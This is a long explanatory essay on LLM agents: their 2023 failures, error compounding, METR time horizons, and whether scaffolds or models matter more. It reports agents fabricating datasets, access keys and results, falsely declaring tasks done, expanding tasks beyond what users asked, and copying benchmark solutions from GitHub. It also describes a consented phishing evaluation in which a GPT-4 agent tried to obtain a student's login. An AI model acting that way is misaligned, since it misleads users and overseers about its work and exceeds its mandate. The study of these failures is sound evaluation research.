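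Kinniment and colleagues describe how a GPT-4 agent failed to obtain a student's university login through a fake email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers were ready to intercept any message. The agent took more than a hundred actions. It asked a helper to research the student but did not mention the university, so the helper researched someone else with the same name. The agent then wrote an email based on that person's interests. To imitate the university's login page, it summarized the real page and worked from the summary, and the resulting page looked nothing like the original. When it tried to put the page online, it entered a made-up email address instead of the one it had, and finally got stuck clicking the wrong part of a sign-up page.

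Most of these steps belonged in a sensible plan, but the agent carried them out badly and did not notice. Kinniment and colleagues found this pattern in many runs. The agents often proposed plausible plans and completed individual steps but could not overcome the difficulties that came up in complex tasks.

The study does not set an upper limit on what GPT-4 could have done with a better scaffold or further training. It provides some evidence that training mattered. The public version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although the two agents also differed in how much text they could read.

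### Where the failures came from

In September 2023, AutoGPT's developers began a list of what makes such an agent succeed or fail. Together, the list and the tests help separate faults in the script from faults in the model.

**Repetition.** Users found that AutoGPT could attempt the same subtask over and over. Developers blamed its memory, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly pointed to the limited context window. This explanation is credible because AutoGPT's prompt could lack the record of an earlier attempt when the model needed it, and the model might then repeat that attempt.

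But forgetting cannot explain all the repetition. METR's scaffolds kept the full history in the prompt until they ran out of space, yet the short descriptions of 11 of the 36 runs that failed outright mention a loop or a repeated mistake. The temperature setting may have contributed. Kinniment and colleagues set it to 0, which makes the model pick the most likely token each time. If a failed command changes the prompt very little, the most likely next command may be the same one. They noted that small changes to the temperature, training or scaffold might affect this behaviour.

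The imitation model in Yang and colleagues' ALFWorld tests had the same problem, and in one game it went to the same cabinet dozens of times in a row. The model had no AutoGPT-style prompt or memory search, so the problem is not specific to those parts of the script.

AutoGPT repeats the user's goals at the top of every prompt, which keeps them in the model's input, but the agent can still reinterpret them. The developers wrote that an agent must stick to its task, during setup and throughout a session, and should not alter or expand it without involving the user. The story-writing agent had expanded its task by planning to tweet a story the user had only asked it to write.

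Agents can also leave out important details when they give work to a helper. METR's agents often omitted information such as account credentials, and the mistake about the student's identity happened in the same way. The fault lies mostly with the model, because METR had written in the prompt that a helper would not see the earlier actions and that the agent should pass on anything critical.

Early users complained that AutoGPT lacked focus and left work half-finished. The developers warned that unnecessary complexity in a prompt can make a model perform worse. A shorter prompt, with fewer commands and fewer loosely related memories, would have reduced the distractions, so at least part of the problem came from the script.

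METR's agents also strayed from their tasks for reasons unrelated to a crowded prompt. One agent, given the dog-counting task, decided to train its own image recognition model and then made up a dataset and access keys for it.

According to the developers, agents often failed to recognise that an action had not worked and continued as if it had, which could lead them to invent results. Yang and colleagues' figures suggest how often this happened in ALFWorld. GPT-3.5 appears to have declared the task complete in 87% of its games, but only 8% of those declarations were correct. For Claude the figures were 79% and 10%. GPT-4 declared completion in 58% of games and was correct in 63% of those.

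The script adds to this problem by accepting the model's claim without checking it. Tools can make it worse by returning too little information. In one METR run, the Claude agent had to make sure its own scaffold would restart after a crash. It guessed incorrectly where the scaffold program was stored and wrote a restart script based on that guess. Saving the restart script produced no error, so the agent had no sign that it was wrong. It then tried to test the restart script with a command that would have shut the agent down if the real scaffold had been on that machine.

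The developers wanted tools to give error messages that an agent could understand, and METR's agents recovered from some mistakes, especially after informative messages. But better messages would not have been enough, because the agents frequently misdiagnosed errors, for instance by concluding that their credentials were invalid when the fault was in their code.

The loop itself makes an agent expensive, because every step needs another model call with a long prompt. The other problems were hard to fix cheaply, as the developers' advice shows. A memory system uses more tokens and may help only in long runs. Separate prompts for planning, acting and checking use even more tokens and mostly help with complex tasks. GPT-4 handled setbacks better than GPT-3.5, but it was slower and cost more.

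The developers nevertheless wrote that if an agent passed a test between 30% and 80% of the time, minor changes to the prompt would probably bring it above 95%. That may have been true of the short tests in their benchmark, but it does not fit METR's results, where the agents failed in so many different ways that no single change to the prompt would have fixed most of the failures.

### Which predictions held

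The internet did not fill with capable bots within a year. After the first reasoning models appeared, Herd added a comment saying that progress had been somewhat slower than he expected, and gave several reasons.

The first was that chain of thought worked less well by default than he had assumed. He argued that people rely on step-by-step reasoning but do not write it down often enough for a model to learn it from ordinary text. Developers had to train models specifically for it, as OpenAI did with o1. *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), from the newsletter Understanding AI, likewise credits a training technique, reinforcement learning, with making later agentic models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 possible.

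This explanation fits the 2023 tests well. AutoGPT required the model to write a plan and a criticism in every reply, and METR's agents could write down their reasoning at any point. Even so, the models often failed to identify what had gone wrong.

Herd's second reason was that agents could not read web pages well without vision. Pages are written in HTML, a code he had expected language models to handle easily, but it is often messy. Developers lost time working around these failures until models could look at a picture of the page instead. Browsing caused several of the failures in METR's study, but the agents also failed at tasks they attempted mainly through shell commands, so poor web access explains only part of the result.

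He also thought that companies had been more enthusiastic about improving models than agents. That may have slowed work on scaffolds, but agents also needed better models.

Mowshowitz's general predictions held up better. The scripts of 2023 remained limited, and agents improved greatly with later models. The best-known agents since 2025 write code, a narrower job than pursuing any goal, as AutoGPT promised to do, and they often work inside a sandbox. He was wrong that repetition would be easy to fix. The agents in METR's August report still got stuck, and in the robot tests of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed one wrong approach with another. His prediction about an agent appearing by the end of 2023 that nobody could shut down also looks doubtful, since Kinniment and colleagues had found that their agents were far from being able to keep running and spread without human help.

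Herd's central claim was that a loop would dramatically raise a model's effective intelligence. This did not hold for AutoGPT with GPT-4, where the loop and its tools added about two correct answers on GAIA's 466 questions. But Herd was predicting the effect of improved loops, and later agents can do far more. The models inside those agents also improved, so their success does not show that he was right about loops.

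## Why do long runs go wrong, and how long can they last now?

The GPT-4 agent that tried to obtain a student's login in 2023 took more than a hundred actions, most of which fit a sensible plan. Over a run that long, even a small chance of error at each action can make at least one mistake likely.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the outcome of one step does not affect the next, the chance of completing the task is

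p × p × … × p = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps, and about a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000.

Setting p^n equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives the length of the longest task the agent can complete at that rate, n = ln(s) / ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to.

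| Accuracy per step | Steps the agent completes half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 |

A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

Agents can also repair some of their mistakes. If an agent catches and fixes a fraction r of its errors, only the rest can ruin the task, and the chance of success becomes

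(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 and repairs a fraction r = 0.9 of its errors, an average of one error per 1,000 steps remains. The agent then completes 100 steps without a remaining error with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%, compared with 37% without repairs. This estimate is generous because it assumes that repairs take no extra steps and that the agent never spoils a correct step. Models often do spoil correct steps in intrinsic self-correction, which uses no external feedback, so in practice a high r usually depends on external feedback such as a failed test.

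### LeCun's argument

In a debate at New York University in March 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used the first formula to argue against language models in general. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes each token based on the tokens before it. If every token has some chance e of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. Sinha and colleagues note that this kind of calculation assumes that the error rate is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself.

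These assumptions don't hold for tokens. They imply that longer answers should be less accurate, but the largest PaLM model was more than three times as accurate on GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning. A clumsy word also rarely ruins a solution, and a model can correct a wrong sum two lines later.

Part of the argument still holds despite these objections. The formula keeps the same shape when an agent can recover from errors, so as long as some fixed share of errors goes unrepaired, the chance of success still falls towards zero as tasks get longer. To complete 10,000 steps half the time at 99% accuracy per step, an agent would have to repair 99.3% of its errors. But the length at which an agent becomes useless depends on p and r, which researchers have to measure and which can both improve.

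### A half-life for agents

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by the time skilled people need to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve for each agent that gives its chance of success at each task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

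The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a very simple model fitted these results about as well as METR's curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in human minutes. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Here t is the length of the task and T50 is the 50% horizon, or the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the p^n model with minutes in place of steps. Ord took the good fit as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

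Ord's model also predicts the horizons at other success rates. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = 0.322 × T50, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes.

The prediction fails badly for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. On METR's original task suite, its 50% horizon was 289 minutes. A constant half-life would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27, nearly eleven times shorter than the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 could do some very long tasks but was much less dependable on moderate ones than a constant half-life implies. Kwa and colleagues had already found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts a factor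 of about three.

### What the gap may mean

One possible explanation is that agents fail most often early in a task and become safer as they go on. Hamilton (2026) tested this by adding a second parameter, k, to the curve, which turns it into what statisticians call a Weibull curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

This is Ord's model when k is 1, and the failure rate falls with time when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord had seen a similar difference in METR's results for people, who succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded on more than 20%.

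Hamilton's analysis convinced Ord, who gave up the constant half-life in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). But the new curve does not fully explain Opus 4.5 either. With k = 0.6, it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and k would have to be about 0.48 to match the measured 27 minutes. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low k and was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate was close to that of other agents. He suggested that the data for a single model might be too noisy.

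A falling curve can also arise without any agent becoming less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the other half. The failure rate is constant within every task, but over the whole set the 50% horizon is about 156 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 38 minutes, where Ord's formula would predict 50. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, and almost all the successes at long lengths come from the easy tasks.

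METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but this doesn't mean it had an even chance of solving every task of that length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that horizon curves of this shape cannot show whether the failure rate falls during a task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in two runs of a task of length t as in one run of a task of length 2t. If the rate rises during a task, the agent is more likely to succeed in the two shorter runs.

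When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For five leading models in METR's first data release, the results were evidence against both a constant and a falling rate. In the second release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test rests on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and a task's difficulty may grow faster than the time people need for it. The paper is also a single-author preprint in which AI assistants did much of the derivation. Still, its finding that the curve is ambiguous seems secure, because the two-group example above is enough to show why. Opus 4.5's gap is good evidence of uneven reliability, but weak evidence about how failure develops within a run.

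### Do earlier errors cause later ones?

Sinha and colleagues studied failure within a run directly, using a task too simple for planning or knowledge to be the problem. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each common five-letter word. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even though the small ones could also do a single addition. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, contrary to the simple model's assumption that p is constant.

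This decline might have come from the length of the text or from the models reacting to mistakes in it. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. This fits the way models learn to continue a text, since a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

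Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but still got worse when it contained them. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Removing old turns from the prompt reduced it, which supports starting a fresh agent for each task, as Ralph does.

Reasoning models behaved differently. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two causes. Reinforcement learning may train a model to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern in the text. The scaffold also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the model's new reasoning did not refer back to its old answers.

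Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six when answering directly, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean at most one lasting error in about 10,000 additions.

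The running-total task leaves out most of what makes agent work hard, because each step has only one correct action and the model never has to decide what to do. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning is also a significant cause of failure for agents on ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop. This may help explain the loops of 2023, when agents repeated failed commands even with a full record of the failure in their context. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model, and found the newer one much more likely to adapt after a mistake than to repeat the action.

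### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how well agents can run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. The agent has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, and each decision affects the money and goods available later. The work on any given day isn't difficult, but a full run can involve more than 20 million tokens.

Some models made a profit in most of their runs, but every model had runs that failed. An agent might misread a delivery schedule, forget an order or drift into long exchanges unrelated to selling drinks, and it rarely returned to the business afterwards. These failures showed no clear link to when the context window filled up, so running out of memory does not seem to be the main cause. One false belief, such as thinking an order has already arrived, can spoil many later decisions that are otherwise sensible.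 The simple formula doesn't account for this because it treats each step as a separate chance to fail.

Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, extends the business to a simulated year, and an Arena version has several agents compete, each with one machine. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark with machines at several sites, tracks separate parts of the work because a final bank balance shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

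### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that avoids these problems by limiting each agent to a single step. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. An agent that couldn't recover from errors would have to make at most about one error in 1.5 million moves to finish half the time.

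The system, called MAKER, combines three methods. It gives each move to a separate model call, which reads only what that move requires, so earlier mistakes and irrelevant text cannot influence it. It discards answers that show signs of error. It asks for each move repeatedly until one answer leads every other by k votes.

The voting is what makes the numbers work. Take the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree on the same wrong move. If each vote is independently right with probability p, the wrong move wins with probability

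1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

With p = 0.99 and a required lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, but the chance of solving the whole puzzle is only 34%. With a lead of four, the chance of a wrong move drops to about one in 96 million, and the chance of solving the puzzle rises to 99%. Each extra vote in the lead divides the error rate by about 99, so reliability grows much faster than the computation required.

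MAKER completed the puzzle of over a million moves with no errors, which is a counterexample to the claim that a system built on a language model must eventually fail as its output gets longer. The result is consistent with the p^n formula, because the system succeeds by making the error rate per step extremely small. The votes also need to be somewhat independent, because if a model makes the same mistake every time it is given a certain position, adding votes won't correct it.

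Few real projects can be handled this way. The puzzle has a known procedure, the positions of the disks provide all the information needed for the next call, and each move has one correct answer. When debugging, an agent may not know the steps in advance, and the next step often depends on what it has already tried. METR uses this kind of work as its typical example of a long task, and would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

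### How long runs last now

METR's time horizons are the most widely used measure of how much agents can do alone. METR usually runs an agent six times on each task, using a scaffold it chooses after trying the model on a smaller set of tasks. The table gives some of METR's reported 50% horizons. They come from two versions of the task suite, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon |
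|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

A horizon of 12 hours refers to the time a person would need, not the time the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The person is assumed to be skilled but new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knows the project could often do the same work sooner.

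The estimates have become less certain as the models have improved. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because its suite contains too few tasks that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the human times for the longest tasks are often only guesses. Results also depend more on the analysis when a model solves nearly every task. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less.

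The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues first put at about seven months, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low.

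*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for models hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found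 none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's time horizons may not apply to ordinary work, because the older tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve unclear goals and other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

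Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the horizons are badly misleading for this reason. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents completing much shorter tasks in real work. He writes that OpenAI's internal task horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His figures and METR's cover different kinds of work, so both can be right, but his are evidence against assuming that an agent with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of any office job.

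### A compiler in two weeks

Some agent projects have gone well beyond METR's 16 hours, with help from people and the tools around them. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. The work took about two weeks, nearly 2,000 agent sessions and $20,000 in model calls. The compiler had about 100,000 lines and could build a version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

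Carlini used a loop like Ralph, so no single run lasted two weeks and a session that went wrong did limited damage. The agents shared their work through files.

The agents wrote the compiler, while Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback they received. When all the agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux build, he had GCC, an established compiler, build most of the files. The agents could then narrow down which files their own compiler got wrong and fix different bugs in parallel. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks that made it harder to submit such changes. The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slowly.

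## How much comes from the loop, and how much from the model?

To finish their compiler, Carlini's agents needed both the tests he built around them and a model capable of writing a compiler. People who build agents disagree about how much the scaffold and the model each contribute. Some think a better scaffold can bring out abilities that a model doesn't use in a plain call. Others think the model limits what an agent can do, so elaborate scaffolds soon become unnecessary.

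In April 2023, the idea that models had unused abilities was called "agent overhang". People worried that if nobody built good scaffolds while models kept improving, the first good scaffold would release a lot of ability at once, so it seemed safer to experiment with weak agents early. Herd's prediction that loops would dramatically raise a model's effective intelligence also assumed that models had a lot of unused ability.

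In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published gains from tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and generating data. They compared the techniques by estimating how much more training compute a developer would need to improve a benchmark score by the same amount. Most techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold.

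These figures include more than loops, because the review also covered fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights but typically uses less than 1% as much compute as the original training. The measure also somewhat supports the ceiling view. If a scaffold is worth a fivefold increase in training compute, a model trained with five times the compute should do as well on that benchmark without the scaffold.

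If the ceiling view is right, scores should differ more between models than between scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold should matter less as models improve.

### Two kinds of comparison

Researchers can run several models in one scaffold, as Yang and colleagues did with AutoGPT, or one model in several scaffolds. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a measure for each. If ȳ_mh is the average score of model m in scaffold h over repeated runs, then

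MV(h) = Var_m(ȳ_mh)

HV(m) = Var_h(ȳ_mh)

Model variance (MV) is how much scores vary between models in the same scaffold. Harness variance (HV) is how much they vary between scaffolds with the same model. The model and scaffold can also interact, so that a scaffold suits some models better than others.

Using the same scaffold for every model can still favour some of them. The scaffold's author may have adjusted the prompts while testing a particular model, or a developer may have trained a model to work in that scaffold. A model may also be incompatible with the scaffold. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed a setting that many scaffolds depended on, so scaffold developers had to update their code before testing the new models.

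Comparing scaffolds on the same model has a different weakness, because scaffolds differ in many ways at once, including their tools, prompts and step limits. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that different teams built the public scaffolds with different engineering budgets, so a performance gap between two of them doesn't show which component caused it.

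Chance can also produce a gap in scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks. But the noise in a single trial was about 0.133, or two tasks, so the paper presents its results as estimates and does not test them for significance.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

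The largest public effort in 2025 to vary both the loop and the model was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). It comprised 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. The researchers built a "Generalist" scaffold with web search, a browser, a Python interpreter, a shell and a file editor, and compared it with scaffolds designed for particular kinds of task.

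On 165 questions from GAIA, they compared the Generalist with Open Deep Research, a scaffold for web research from the company Hugging Face.

| Model | Generalist | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, high reasoning | 64.8% ($666) | not listed |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% ($273) | 57.6% ($1,686) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 64.2% ($122) | 35.8% ($114) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.4% ($131) | 37.0% ($415) |
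| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% ($74) | 50.3% ($110) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7% ($8) | 19.4% ($19) |

Opus 4's best score was 64.8% in the Generalist, with high reasoning effort, and 57.6% in Open Deep Research, without it. The Open Deep Research run cost more than twice as much. Because the effort settings differ, these scores are not a fair comparison of the scaffolds. Without high effort in either scaffold, Opus 4 did far better in Open Deep Research. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in the Generalist with or without high effort, and GPT-4.1 scored almost the same in both scaffolds.

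Most of HAL's figures come from single runs, since repeating them was too expensive. High reasoning raised Opus 4's score in the Generalist by 34 points but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by only 8, so one of the Opus runs may have been unusual.

The pattern was different on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Scaffolds compared | Which did better with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | SWE-Agent and the Generalist | SWE-Agent in 11 of 12 comparisons |
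| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) | CORE-Agent and the Generalist | CORE-Agent in 9 of 12 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | Self-Debug and the Generalist | Self-Debug in 7 of 7 |
| Online Mind2Web (using live websites) | Browser-Use and SeeAct | Browser-Use for every Claude model, SeeAct for most OpenAI models |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | One with tools and one without | Tools in 3 of 9, no tools in 4, equal in 2 |

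Scaffolds built for a particular job usually did better than the general one, called the Generalist, but a more elaborate scaffold did not always help. Self-Debug, a loop in which the model improves its program over several rounds, beat the Generalist and cost less with all seven models. On SciCode, o4-mini without tools solved 9.2% of the problems for $1.74, while o3 with tools reached the same score for $111.

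The scaffold also changed the gap between the models. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and GPT-4.1 scored 44% in SWE-Agent, but they scored 42% and 2% in the Generalist. Another OpenAI model, o3, fell from 46% to zero. Since o3 solved nearly half the tasks in SWE-Agent, something about the Generalist must have prevented it from solving them.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* uses drops of this kind to argue that scaffolds matter more than models. It lists losses of 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and nearly 48 for o4-mini, and calls them much larger than the spread between models in either scaffold. But that isn't true of Kapoor and colleagues' full table, where models' scores ranged from 0% to 54% in SWE-Agent and from 0% to 46% in the Generalist.

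### When a scaffold suits one model

A few weeks later, a change of scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. HAL's team had scored the model at 42%. When Carlini ran it in Claude Code, the score rose to 78%, according to HAL's account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. It reached 95% after the team corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one that had become impossible.

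The older Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, at 42.2% on HAL's results page for *Claude Code*.

| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 77.8% | 59.9% |
| Average | 46.6% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

In CORE-Agent, the newer model scores lower than the older one, but in Claude Code it scores 36 points higher. On average, changing either the model or the scaffold makes a difference of about 13 points, so the two look equally important. If their effects simply added up, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code would score about 53.3 + 6.6 + 6.7 = 66.6%, but it scored 11 points more. By this breakdown, the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for about 58% of the variation in the four scores, and the model and the scaffold account for about 21% each.

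HAL's team was unsure why. The newer Claude models may have been better tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. The second explanation would fit the ceiling view, because instructions that make up for a weakness hinder a model that no longer has it. But Sonnet 4, which is older than Opus 4.1, also did better in Claude Code (47% compared with 33%), so the model's age or strength does not explain everything.

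### Minimal scaffolds for coding

SWE-bench and its successors give an agent a real problem from a software project and check the solution with the tests written for the original fix. SWE-Agent gives the model special commands for viewing and editing code, while mini-SWE-agent gives it only a shell. If the special commands were essential, models would do badly with mini-SWE-agent.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in this minimal scaffold and others in their developers' own scaffolds. Its table includes these results.

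| Model | Scaffold | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

With only a shell, Kimi K3 matched GPT-6 Astra within the margin of error. On the hard tasks, models running in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, scored from 52.9% to 88.2%, so much depended on the model. The table doesn't show how far the scores of Opus 5 or Astra would drop in the minimal scaffold. In a separate comparison of scaffolds with openly available models, Dan and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold affected cost more than accuracy.

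Most agents solve nearly every task in this benchmark, so it can show little about how much a better scaffold helps. Scaffolds made more difference on the older SWE-bench Verified. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites independent monitoring that found gaps of up to 11 to 15 points between scaffolds with the same model.

The tasks have also been unreliable. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the first version of SWE-Bench Pro. In 141 of them, the main problem was that the tests required something that wasn't in the instructions. Agents could also find the published solutions online. One leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of them after the researchers blocked the site. A scaffold with web access can therefore look better just because its agent can find the answer. The new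 version allows no network access except to the model.

### Averages over many benchmarks

The best evidence for the ceiling view comes from Shi, Lin and colleagues' *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026). They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times per setting. Each model ran both in Terminus-2, a scaffold that accepts models from any developer, and in its own developer's scaffold (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI).

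After adjustment for the difficulty of each benchmark, the estimated effects of the models ranged over 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those of the scaffolds over 0.087, about a fifth as much. Shi and colleagues conclude that a scaffold can affect performance but cannot replace the model's abilities.

The ratio depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. The models ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, while all four scaffolds were competent general-purpose designs. Similar models and very different scaffolds would have given a lower ratio. A gap of nearly nine points can also reverse the order of two leading models. But the finding covers far more tasks than HAL's comparisons, and it suggests that people who already have a good scaffold will usually gain more from a better model than from another good scaffold.

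The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. When passing a task required 80% of the credit, stronger models' results varied less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73). When passing required full credit, there was almost no relationship (+0.16). Perhaps strong models can get most of a task right in any scaffold but still need a suitable one to finish the details.

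### Keeping a model's earlier thoughts

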